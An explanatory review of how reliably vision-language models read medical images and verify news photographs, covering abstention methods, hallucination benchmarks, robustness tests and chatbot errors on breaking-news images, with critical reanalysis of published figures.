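Suppose a hospital sends a model 1,000 images. The sources conflict in 100 of them, and the model gets all 100 wrong. It also gets 3 per cent of the other 900 wrong, or 27 images, so its overall error rate is 12.7 per cent. The hospital then adds a detector that flags 80 per cent of the conflicts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 900. The model declines to answer when the detector flags an image.

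| | Images | Withheld | Answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Normal cases | 900 | 90 | 810 | 24.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 830 | 44.3 |

Selective error is 44.3/830, or about 5.3 per cent, at 83 per cent coverage. This assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag normal cases the model gets wrong than those it gets right. The improvement requires more staff time, because people must read 170 images, 87 of which the model would have answered correctly. The 20 conflicts the detector missed still cause almost half of the remaining errors.

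The benefit also depends on how common conflicts are. If only 10 of the 1,000 images contained a conflict, the same detector would reduce error from 4.0 to 3.2 per cent, and only 8 of its 107 flags would be for real conflicts. A hospital therefore needs to know its rate of conflicts to judge whether a detector is worthwhile.

A comparison of two methods is fair only at the same coverage, because a method that answers fewer questions will usually look more accurate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this point about text models. Training fixes the coverage of a model that learns to abstain, like those of Carragher and colleagues, so a tester should adjust the other method's cut-off to match.

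### Asking the model how sure it is

Researchers have proposed many rules for deciding when a model should abstain, most of which belong to one of these families:

| Method | The model answers if | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Its confidence exceeds a cut-off | None | Right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones |
| Semantic entropy | Its repeated answers mean the same thing | None | Wrong answers vary more than right ones |
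| Conformal methods | A score exceeds a cut-off set on labelled local cases | Selective error stays below a chosen limit, with a chosen probability | Future cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones |

The confidence can be a rating that the model generates or a number that software computes from the probabilities of the words in the answer. Generated ratings have been inaccurate on medical images. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested five open models on three sets of medical questions: SLAKE (radiology), PATH-VQA (pathology) and GMAI-MMBench (more than forty clinical tasks). When the models were asked to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, their ratings differed from their accuracy by 30 to 47 points on average.

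On general image tasks, *SIEVES* (2026) reports an even worse result for the model Pixel-Reasoner, which answered about half of the questions correctly. No cut-off on its stated confidence kept selective error within 30 per cent, so its coverage at that limit was zero. A separately trained selector reached 44.8 per cent coverage at the same limit.

Word probabilities are somewhat better but unreliable. *ModaLens* (2026) used them to decide which medical answers to withhold, then averaged the error rate on the remaining answers over all levels of coverage (the share of questions answered). On OmniMedVQA, this average was 0.304, compared with 0.382 for withholding answers at random. On SLAKE, it was 0.228, worse than the 0.169 for random withholding, though that test had only 186 questions and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

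### Asking fifteen times

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. It needs only the output, so a hospital can use it with a commercial model. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer 706 questions about radiology images 15 times each, at a setting that makes the output vary. The model then sorted its own answers into groups with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

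H = −Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 when all differ. The researchers tried withholding questions with entropy above 0.6, and then above 0.3.

The lower limit is less strict than it sounds. If a model gives one diagnosis nine times and another six times, H is 0.292 and the answer passes. When the model gives just two diagnoses, the question is withheld only if they split eight to seven.

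At the lower limit, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7 to 76.3 per cent, with coverage of 47 per cent. GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8 to 68.3 per cent, with coverage of 71 per cent. (The paper prints 63.8 for GPT-4.1, but its per-dataset results and reported gain both imply 68.3.) GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, and nearly a quarter of its remaining answers were still wrong.

Much of the gain came from dropping questions about abnormalities, which are difficult and are what a hospital most wants to know about. The larger of the two datasets has 125 questions each on the type of scan, the plane, the organ and the abnormality. The filter withheld GPT-4o's answers to 114 of the abnormality questions but to only 11 of those on the type of scan. If accuracy on each type had stayed the same, this change in the mix of questions would have raised overall accuracy from 59.0 to 72.6 per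 cent. Accuracy actually rose to 79.0 per cent, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the mix. Refusing every abnormality question, without calculating entropy, would have given 74.1 per cent at a higher coverage.

### Buying a guarantee with labelled cases

Conformal methods use a hospital's own labelled cases to make a promise about future ones. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 questions with known answers and some confidence score for the model. For each possible cut-off, it counts how many answers pass and how many of those are wrong. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, which allows for the chance that the sample was a lucky one. Finally, it chooses the cut-off with the highest coverage whose bound is no higher than a tolerance α. If no cut-off qualifies, the model answers nothing. The result is a guarantee of the form

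P(selective error ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With α at 20 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, a hospital that follows this procedure has at most a one in 20 chance of choosing a cut-off that breaks the 20 per cent limit. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies the same idea to individual claims in a response, so a model can withhold one claim and keep the rest.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the labelled and future cases is equally likely. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this assumption, and the hospital then has to label more cases and start again.

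Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a method of this type called Learn-then-Test, and their results show why the upper bound matters. When they chose the cut-off from the observed error alone, the error on new questions exceeded 20 per cent in 409 of 778 trials, compared with 1 of 210 when they used the bound.

The drawback is low coverage. At the largest label budgets, the researchers got the best results when they used half of the labels to train a confidence estimator, a small network that takes the model's internal states as input, and the other half to set the cut-off. The table shows the coverage they could certify with one such estimator at a 20 per cent tolerance, averaged over five draws of labels.

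| Model | SLAKE: accuracy (%) | SLAKE: certified coverage (%) | PATH-VQA: accuracy (%) | PATH-VQA: certified coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 14B | 72.3 | 70.0 | 43.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 68.4 | 64.9 | 46.8 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.6 | 52.3 | 44.9 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8 | 12.4 | 31.5 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 47.5 | 0 | 30.8 | 0 |

The SLAKE results needed 1,000 labelled questions and the PATH-VQA results 2,500. With fewer labels, it can be better to keep an existing estimator and use every label to set the cut-off. At 500 SLAKE questions, this approach certified 48.7 per cent of Qwen3-VL's answers, while splitting the labels certified only 5.1 per cent.

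An error rate of one in five is far too high for most clinical purposes, but under stricter limits the models can answer few questions. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, the best single model could answer 26.9 per cent of the SLAKE questions. At 5 per cent, the researchers could not certify any answers from any model. They also cite *Look Again Before You Abstain*, which found that keeping hallucinations below 5 per cent on a test of whether objects are present required abstaining on more than 80 per cent of claims.

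These results come from general-purpose open models, and a more accurate model would probably do better. However, the SLAKE calibration and test questions were about the same images, so the certificates don't cover new patients. When the researchers corrected for this, the coverage they could certify across all five models together fell from 37.6 to 30.6 per cent.

### Confidently following an expectation

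All of these methods depend on a score that falls when the model is likely to be wrong, but in a knowledge conflict the score may not fall. Suppose a model is shown a three-legged peacock, is asked how many legs it has, and gives the answer "two" a probability of 98 per cent. If the question is repeated 15 times, the probability that every answer is "two" is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74 per cent, and in that case the semantic entropy is zero. Repeating the question measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread, and strong prior knowledge concentrates them on one answer.

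Wienholt and colleagues call a consistently repeated error a "confident hallucination". GPT-4.1 answered 31 of their 125 abnormality questions consistently enough to pass the lower limit, but only three of those answers were right. Its accuracy on the 31 was 9.7 per cent, slightly lower than the 12.8 per cent it scored on all 125. Wienholt and colleagues suggest comparing the answers of different models, but doubt that this would eliminate the problem. Models trained on similar data are likely to have learned many of the same associations.

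Confidence may also reflect the question more than the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the question text alone whether a model's answer would be correct. On SLAKE, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the best confidence estimator trained on ordinary photographs. A score based on the question alone would be the same for a normal chest film and for one that shows the heart on the right. Estimators trained on medical questions did add some information beyond the question text.

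A more direct test used 5,000 questions from GMAI-MMBench. The researchers replaced each medical image with three unrelated photographs, one at a time, and identified the answers that never changed. A useful confidence score should be lower for these answers, since the model apparently didn't need the image. None of the trained estimators gave them significantly lower scores, and two gave them scores about 2 points higher. Only the probability that the model assigned to its own answer being correct was significantly lower, by 1.36 points. However, the unchanged answers were only 1.71 points less accurate than the others, so even an ideal score would have been only slightly lower for them. The test is less informative about conflicts, where the model may be wrong nearly every time.

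Some newer methods account for the image when estimating uncertainty. *UniVRSE* (2025) attributes overconfident hallucinations in medical models to strong language priors, and uses an entropy that reflects how sensitive a response is to the image. *VIHD* (2026) collects one set of answers normally and another with some of the visual tokens masked, then computes the entropy of the two sets combined. When masking barely changes the answers, the method treats the two sets as reinforcing each other. This makes sense for questions a model can answer from almost any part of the image, such as what type of scan it is. But answers based on the model's expectations would also stay the same under masking, so the method could make the model look more certain when it is ignoring the image.

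*EVADE* (2026) has the model zoom in on a region it selects and can abstain if the close-up and the whole image lead to different answers. This could catch an expectation that depends on the surroundings, such as the stadium around the batsman. It would fail if the model selected the wrong region or if the close-up led to the same expectation.

A conformal guarantee doesn't remove the problem either, because it limits only the average error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases, of which 20 contain a conflict. It gets all 20 wrong and errs on 2 per cent of the others, which makes about 40 errors, or 4 per cent. A guarantee of at most 5 per cent error would hold even though the model got every conflict wrong. If the share of conflicts then rose from 2 to 10 per cent, perhaps because a software fault had started attaching notes to the wrong patients, the error rate would reach 11.8 per cent.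 The guarantee would no longer apply, but the model's confidence might not reflect the change.

A hospital therefore has to measure how often a system abstains on a conflict set, meaning test cases in which the sources disagree or the evidence is missing, and how often the same system abstains unnecessarily on ordinary cases. SegSub's retrained models show why the hospital needs both measurements. They learned to abstain on contradictory pairs of images, but they also abstained on most of the harmless pairs.

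## False and missed findings in medical images

A single radiology report may correctly describe an enlarged heart, omit a broken rib and describe nonexistent fluid around a lung. Marking the whole report right or wrong would hide these differences, so researchers count fabrications and omissions finding by finding.

### From a report to a list of errors

The usual method starts with software that extracts the findings from the model's text. The software has to handle negation, because "no evidence of pneumothorax" mentions a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) only to rule it out. It then compares the findings with a reference, usually a radiologist's report on the same image. A finding only in the model's text counts as a fabrication, and one only in the reference counts as an omission. Finally, a person or another model grades each error by the harm it could do.

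A simpler method, counting the words that two reports share, can score a wrong report above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "There is a small left pleural effusion", meaning fluid around the left lung. "There is a small right pleural effusion" matches six of its seven words but puts the fluid on the wrong side. "A little fluid has collected around the left lung" is correct but shares only "a" and "left". Zou and colleagues built 100 pairs of statements in which one fits the image and the other has a small edit that makes it wrong. The edit changes the side, the severity, the finding or whether the finding is negated.

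*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) sorts errors into three grades of severity. Calling a finding "mild" when the reference doesn't state its severity is minor, putting a real finding on the wrong side is moderate, and inventing a pneumothorax on a normal film is dangerous, because a doctor might insert a chest tube that the patient doesn't need. The moderate grade looks too lenient when the finding on the wrong side is a pneumothorax, because draining the wrong side is dangerous.

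Reference labels can also be misleading. Zou and colleagues had two language models compare each generated phrase with the radiologist's report and kept the labels on which both models agreed. In one of their published examples, "Bilateral pleural effusion" is labeled a hallucination, although the report mentions minimal effusions on both sides.

### Six models and 856 chest films

Wang and Li tested six models on 856 frontal chest films of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a single institution. Of the films, 153 were normal. The researchers gave each model three requests per film: describe all findings, say whether one named finding is present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). This produced 15,408 responses. Five of the models are general-purpose. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, is a medical research model that matches the film against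 a fixed list of findings instead of writing text. None of the six is a commercial radiology product.

The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one error. Wang and Li count omissions as hallucinations, so "any error" covers both false and missed findings.

| Model | Any error, all films | Any error, normal films | Severe error, all films | Severe error, normal films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
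| BiomedCLIP | 61.9 | 7.6 | 36.4 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 67.1 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1 | 54.0 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2 | 89.1 | 43.0 | 66.7 |
| InternVL2 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82.3 | 43.4 | 80.2 | 55.2 |

For some models, the severe-error figure is higher than the "any error" figure, which is possible only because the two columns come from different methods. A keyword search produced the "any error" figures, and a Gemini model acting as judge produced the severe-error figures, except those for GPT-5.1, which also come from the keyword search.

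The judge's figures deserve little confidence. Two co-authors trained in clinical informatics checked 210 of the responses it had assessed. They found 38 free of errors, and the judge had reported an error in 34 of those 38. The paper summarises the agreement as an F1 of 0.907, which sounds excellent. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, with recall R, the share of faulty responses that the judge flags:

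F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A judge that flags every response has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of responses that contain errors, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Here p was 172/210, or 0.82, so flagging everything would have scored 0.90. The keyword search did much better in a similar check, with a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.943.

Error rates depended heavily on the type of request. The five models that write text made errors in 96.5 to 98.8 per cent of differential diagnoses and 81.7 to 97.2 per cent of descriptions, but in only 20.8 to 65.0 per cent of answers about a named finding. The rates for differential diagnoses are probably too high, because the keyword search can count pneumonia as a fabrication even when the model lists it only as one possibility, which may be what the user asked for.

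The answers about named findings look better than they are because "yes" was correct for 79 per cent of the questions. A model that always said yes would be wrong 21 per cent of the time, and the two lowest error rates were almost exactly that, at 20.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 20.9 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT. When Wang and Li gave equal weight to findings that were present and absent, these two models scored 52.7 and 50.0 per cent, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.1 made more errors, 29.8 per cent, but scored 74.2 per cent on the balanced measure. Wang and Li recommend yes/no questions as a low-resource first defence against hallucination, but a hospital that followed this advice and picked the model with the lowest error rate would get one that says yes to nearly everything.

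### Disease on healthy films

A normal film has no findings to omit, so every error the keyword search found there is a fabrication. The five text-writing models fabricated findings in 43.4 to 89.1 per cent of their responses to normal films.

Wang and Li also report that hallucinations were most severe on normal films, where 51.9 per cent were in the top grade, compared with 27.4 to 43.8 per cent on abnormal films. These seem to be shares of all hallucinations, not of responses. Normal films had the highest share of responses with a severe error for only one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The grading also contributes to the pattern, since Wang and Li use an invented finding on a normal film as their example of a dangerous error. Models clearly often invent disease in healthy patients, but the evidence that these errors are worse than those on other films is much weaker.

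Across all films, the models most often fabricated common findings: lung opacity (29.6 per cent), pleural effusion (28.2 per cent) and an enlarged heart (24.1 per cent). They most often missed rare findings, with omission rates of 79.8 per cent for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest), 75.0 per cent for fractures and 71.2 per cent for pneumothorax.

Wang and Li attribute both patterns to the training data. If abnormal reports and common findings are over-represented there, a model will learn to report abnormalities, especially common ones, whatever the film shows. The same mechanism would lead a model to count two legs on a three-legged peacock. This explanation is plausible, but *HalluCXR* doesn't test it, because it neither compares the errors with any model's training data nor varies that data. Fractures and pneumothoraces can also be small and faint, which would make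 them easy to miss however many examples a model was trained on. The rates for rare findings are also uncertain, because only 18 films had a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax. A proper test would retrain one model with different proportions of each finding, or compare common and rare findings that are equally easy to see.

### Letting the models vote

When models make different mistakes, comparing their outputs can reveal errors. Wang and Li counted how many of the six models' outputs mentioned each finding and tried several minimum counts for accepting it. They also tried two weighted voting rules. One gave more weight to models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy, and the other to models that had been reliable on that finding.

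The reference labels contain about 161 findings per 100 films, out of a possible 1,200. The last two columns show the published rates converted to counts per 100 films.

| Rule for reporting a finding | Fabrication rate | Omission rate | Fabricated per 100 films | Missed per 100 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model mentions it | 0.329 | 0.124 | 342 | 20 |
| At least two models | 0.149 | 0.300 | 155 | 48 |
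| At least three models | 0.054 | 0.530 | 56 | 86 |
| At least four models | 0.008 | 0.727 | 8 | 117 |
| Votes weighted by confidence record | 0.099 | 0.358 | 103 | 58 |
| Votes weighted by record on that finding | 0.050 | 0.519 | 52 | 84 |

The paper's headline figure, an 84.8 per cent cut in fabrication, comes from comparing the last row with the first. The first rule reports every finding that any of six models mentions. Hardly anyone would use it, so the figure overstates the benefit over a single good model. The last rule also misses more than half of the findings present, and two in five of the findings it reports are still false. Wang and Li propose voting only as a filter before a radiologist reads the film. Even then, a short list of findings could be dangerous if the radiologist assumed it was complete.

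They also suggest flagging long responses for review, because responses with errors averaged 1,297 characters and those without errors averaged 402. Much of this difference comes from the type of request. Among descriptions alone, a response with errors was longer than one without errors only 64.5 per cent of the time. For yes/no questions, using length to identify errors worked slightly worse than chance.

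### Which step goes wrong

A radiologist reading a cancer scan identifies the body part, looks for lesions, describes them and then makes a diagnosis. In *Med-StepBench*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested models on each of these steps using 12,500 PET/CT scans, which combine an image of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer with a CT scan of its anatomy. They wrote true statements from clinicians' annotations and made some false, for example by placing kidneys in an image of the head and neck or changing a lesion's size. This produced more than a million pairs of images and statements. The models had to decide whether each statement fitted the scan, and the table gives their F1 scores for spotting false English statements.

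| Model | Anatomy | Lesions | Features | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Med-Flamingo (medical) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| MedM-VL 2D (medical) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

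The general models recognised the anatomy almost perfectly but did much worse on every later step. Half of the statements about features and diagnoses are false, so a model that rejected every statement would score 0.67 on those two steps. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly higher than that, and most of the others scored lower.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that errors spread from one step to the next, but their main test doesn't show this. The models judged prepared statements one step at a time and didn't write their own reports, so the results only show which kinds of claims models check badly. To test whether an early mistake causes a later one, the researchers would have to correct the first mistake in a model's own report and see whether the diagnosis changed.

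A written explanation could also mislead the models. When Nguyen and colleagues attached a plausible but wrong rationale from a clinician, the share of false statements detected fell from 88 to 70 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 96 to 74 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rationales written by a language model didn't have this effect on either model. But precision was about 0.50 with and without the clinicians' rationales. If half of the statements were false, as in the later steps, the models rejected true and false statements at nearly the same rate in both conditions.

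Zou and colleagues try to find hallucinated phrases in reports that a model has already written. Their method, CLEAR, locates the part of the image that a phrase seems to describe, blurs it and asks the same model for a new report. If the new report still contains the phrase, the phrase may not have depended on the image. CLEAR combines this result with other signs into a risk score. For MedGemma's reports on MIMIC-CXR X-rays, it gave a hallucinated phrase a higher score than a supported one 79.75 per cent of the time, compared with 76.60 per cent for the best existing method.

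The paper's more impressive figure, 90.23 per cent on a measure of precision and recall, is high largely because so many phrases were labelled as hallucinations. On another model's reports, a simple method that ranked phrases worse than chance still scored 71.54 per cent on that measure. CLEAR also has trouble with statements that something is absent or normal. These made up 87.4 per cent of the hallucinations it missed, though they are also very common in reports. "There is no pleural effusion" is a hallucination when the film shows one, and it falsely reassures the reader, as an omission would. Blurring the image is a poor test of such a phrase, because a model that overlooked the fluid in the sharp image will also overlook it in the blurred one.

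### Does medical training help?

Further training on medical images and text might reduce these errors. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared two general models with their medical counterparts: Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med. The tasks were to detect brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and a type of breast cancer, with 100 images per task, half of them showing the disease.

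On brain tumours, MedGemma's F1 was 83 per cent, compared with 70 for Gemma, but LLaVA-Med's was 25, compared with 66 for LLaVA. On breast cancer, MedGemma scored 38 per cent, less than Gemma. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical training gives no consistent advantage. Two pairs of small models are not enough to establish this for medical training in general. The LLaVA models also differed in version (1.6 for LLaVA and 1.5 for LLaVA-Med), so the gap between them may not be due to medical training alone.

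The wording of the question often mattered as much as the training. MedGemma got 56 per cent of the pneumonia cases right when "Pneumonia" was option A and 75 per cent when it was option B. A larger MedGemma was also the least stable model in the brain-scan study by Khoramfar and colleagues. With each of the six wordings, LLaVA-Med gave the same answer for every film and so got exactly 50 per cent right. Its F1 was 67 per cent for the four wordings where that answer was positive and zero for the other two.

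McLaughlin and colleagues then asked the models only to describe each image, and had GPT-5.1 make the diagnosis from the description. For skin cancer, this raised Gemma's F1 by 23 points, to 65 per cent, so its descriptions contained information that it didn't use when answering directly. For breast cancer, the results stayed close to chance.

### Blurred, noisy and rotated scans

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) added faults such as those caused by patient movement and machine noise to 200 brain MRI scans, 200 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays. Weak faults left the images readable, while strong ones were meant to make them useless. The models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma, so the results describe systems from 2024 and 2025.

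| | Brain MRI | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images (%) | 64.5 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| Relative change with weak faults (%) | −3.34 | −9.06 | −10.46 |
| Strongly distorted images flagged as poor (%) | 19.4 | 12.8 | 11.5 |

Some drops were much larger than the averages. Weak noise lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76.0 to 46.6 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some faults raised accuracy. Slight cropping, for example, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on brain tumours by 13.3 per cent, which suggests that its original answers depended on more than the tumour.

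The last row matters most for safety, because a model should abstain when the image is useless. The test may be a little too strict, since the strong faults include rotation, which a radiologist can undo. The answer format also made a large difference. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9 per cent of a set of distorted brain scans when it could answer freely, but only 5.1 per cent when it had to fill in a fixed structure. A hospital that requires structured output for its database could therefore prevent the model from reporting a bad scan.

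### Models and radiologists on the same images

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 difficult cases that a specialist should be able to diagnose from the image alone. Four radiologists scored 83 per cent on average and four trainees 45 per cent. The general-purpose models did worse, with GPT-5 at 30 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29, o3 at 23, Grok-4 at 12 and Claude Opus 4.1 at only 1. The prompt required a single diagnosis and allowed no expression of uncertainty, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would have asked for help.

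Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), from the same laboratory, CRASH Lab, reported that Google's new model had scored 51 per cent. Progress from 30 to 51 per cent so quickly is remarkable, but the comparison with trainees is doubtful. The original paper's breakdown gives trainees 57 per cent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays, which averages to 56 per cent over the 50 cases, not 45. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro still scored lower than the trainees.

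A second version of the exam has 200 cases and lets models rate their confidence or answer "I don't know". Many of the 16 models tested gave wrong findings with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

The gap between models and human readers is narrower on less unusual films. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three human readers answered questions about 80 chest films and scored 58.8, 73.8 and 81.3 per cent. Their majority answer was right in 76.3 per cent of cases. Google's Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model, was right on 69.0 per cent of the 71 cases counted for it, 11.3 points behind the majority on the same cases. With so few films, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 22 points. The model did better than the weakest reader, so a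 comparison with a single reader could have favoured either the model or the human.

Models built for radiology may be much better, but the largest study of them comes from their maker. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* is a press release about investigational models that draft reports for radiologists to edit. The company ran the models on 237,905 past CT and X-ray exams that radiologists had read without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases where the model, the original report or both had flagged a finding, without knowing which had flagged it. The models detected additional confirmed findings for all 50 conditions, about 40 per cent more on average. On chest X-rays, the gain was 46.5 per cent for pneumothorax and 57.5 per cent for lung nodules or masses.

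If these figures hold up, radiologists' everyday reports miss a great deal, and some of the findings that researchers count as "fabrications" because they are absent from such reports are real. The blinded panel is therefore a better reference than the original report. But a count of additional findings doesn't measure a model's omissions. If the original reports contained 100 confirmed pneumothoraces, and the model found 46 others but overlooked 60 of the 100, it would still have added 46 per cent. Mosaic Clinical Technologies says that clinically significant errors were no more common in the drafts than in the original reports, and describes these data as preliminary. The panels also never saw the exams on which neither the model nor the radiologist had flagged anything, so they could not catch a tumour that both had missed on those exams.

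## Checking news photographs

Unlike a radiologist, who can check a model's report by looking at the film again, an editor often can't check a caption by looking at the photograph again, because the date, the place and the photographer's name are usually not in the picture.

### Four questions about one picture

Checking a news photograph means answering at least four questions: whether the image is genuine, edited or generated; who made it; when and where it was made; and whether it shows what the caption describes. A genuine photograph can still have the wrong date, the wrong credit and a false caption.

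Garbled lettering can show that an image was generated, and a licence plate can narrow down the country where a photograph was taken. But many scenes look alike. The researcher Diesbach told the news agency AFP that a photograph of a starving child could come from "pretty much any country where there is famine" (Al-Monitor, 2025).

An out-of-context image is a genuine image presented with a false account of its time, place or event. People who spread such images choose ones that suit the story. If someone posts a photograph of last year's flood with the caption "Our high street this morning", the water, cars and shopfronts match the caption. A model that only checks whether the picture and caption match will miss the error. The caption conflicts with the photograph's history, which is in neither the image nor the text, and probably not in the model's parametric knowledge either.

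### Events newer than the training data

In January 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the reply began "That didn't happen." That version's training data ended in September 2024, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

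Wired called this expected behaviour for models with old training data. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which wrote the article, disagreed. It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, two days after the raid, and got the right answer from a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the earlier error to ChatGPT being inconsistent about when it searches. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that the news was probably available to search tools from the start, since Claude and Google had not made the mistake.

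Wired asked about the event, not a picture, but the same error would lead an assistant to reject an authentic photograph of Maduro in custody. Searching the news would fix that error. However, finding reports of the capture could also lead the assistant to accept a fake picture of it, because the reports confirm that the event happened, not that a given picture shows it. One widely shared AI-generated image showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, but PolitiFact pointed out that the agents in the authentic images did not wear fatigues.

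Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, has several times matched new photographs to older crises that had already had years of coverage. It said photographs of hungry children in Gaza were taken in Yemen in 2016, although the Associated Press image library names the photographer and dates them to 23 July 2025, according to AAP's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*. DW found that Grok had assigned another Gaza photograph to Iraq in 2014. These mistakes look like the peacock error from the counting tests, but the reports can't establish the cause.

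On 28 February 2026, strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the burden of proof fell on the victims. Gemini and Grok reportedly attributed the photograph to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*. In the same war, Grok identified an AI-generated video of missiles falling on a city as real footage, according to Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*.

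### Asking before and after the fact-check

Most such cases come to light because somebody notices a bad answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began collecting them more systematically in February 2026. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5. In the first five months, the reporters found 39 major errors, some of them about text alone.

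| Type of error | What the picture or video really was | What the models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accepted | AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window | Real (Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Fake accepted | Video-game clip of a jet being shot down | Real footage of Israeli missile defences (ChatGPT) |
| Real footage rejected | Market fire in the United Arab Emirates, 2020 | AI-generated (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
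| Real footage misplaced | Religious procession in Poland | Protest in Southampton (Gemini 3.1 Pro); Polish farmers protesting (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Real image misplaced | Traffic jam in Armenia | People leaving Crimea (Grok); the Burning Man festival in Nevada (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many claims the reporters tested. If they put 100 claims to all five models, 39 wrong answers would be about 8 per cent of the total, but with 20 claims they would be 39 per cent. Fact-checkers also chose the claims, and they pick doubtful ones that are already spreading, which are probably harder than the average question about a picture.

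The choice of claims also affects the mix of errors. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false, so the models had many chances to accept a fake and few to reject something real. Models do reject real images, however. In March, Grok repeatedly labelled a real photograph of a fire in Glasgow as AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Grok also wrongly gave Tel Aviv as the location of a genuine video of the fire, matching the false caption.

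Models often answered more accurately after Full Fact published its fact-checks, and they often cited those articles. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after publication. But two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real picture from the Artemis II mission. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor. A correct answer after publication mainly shows that a model can find a fact-check, which is of little use to a newsroom that has to write the fact-check itself.

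Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. However, Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were presumably online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

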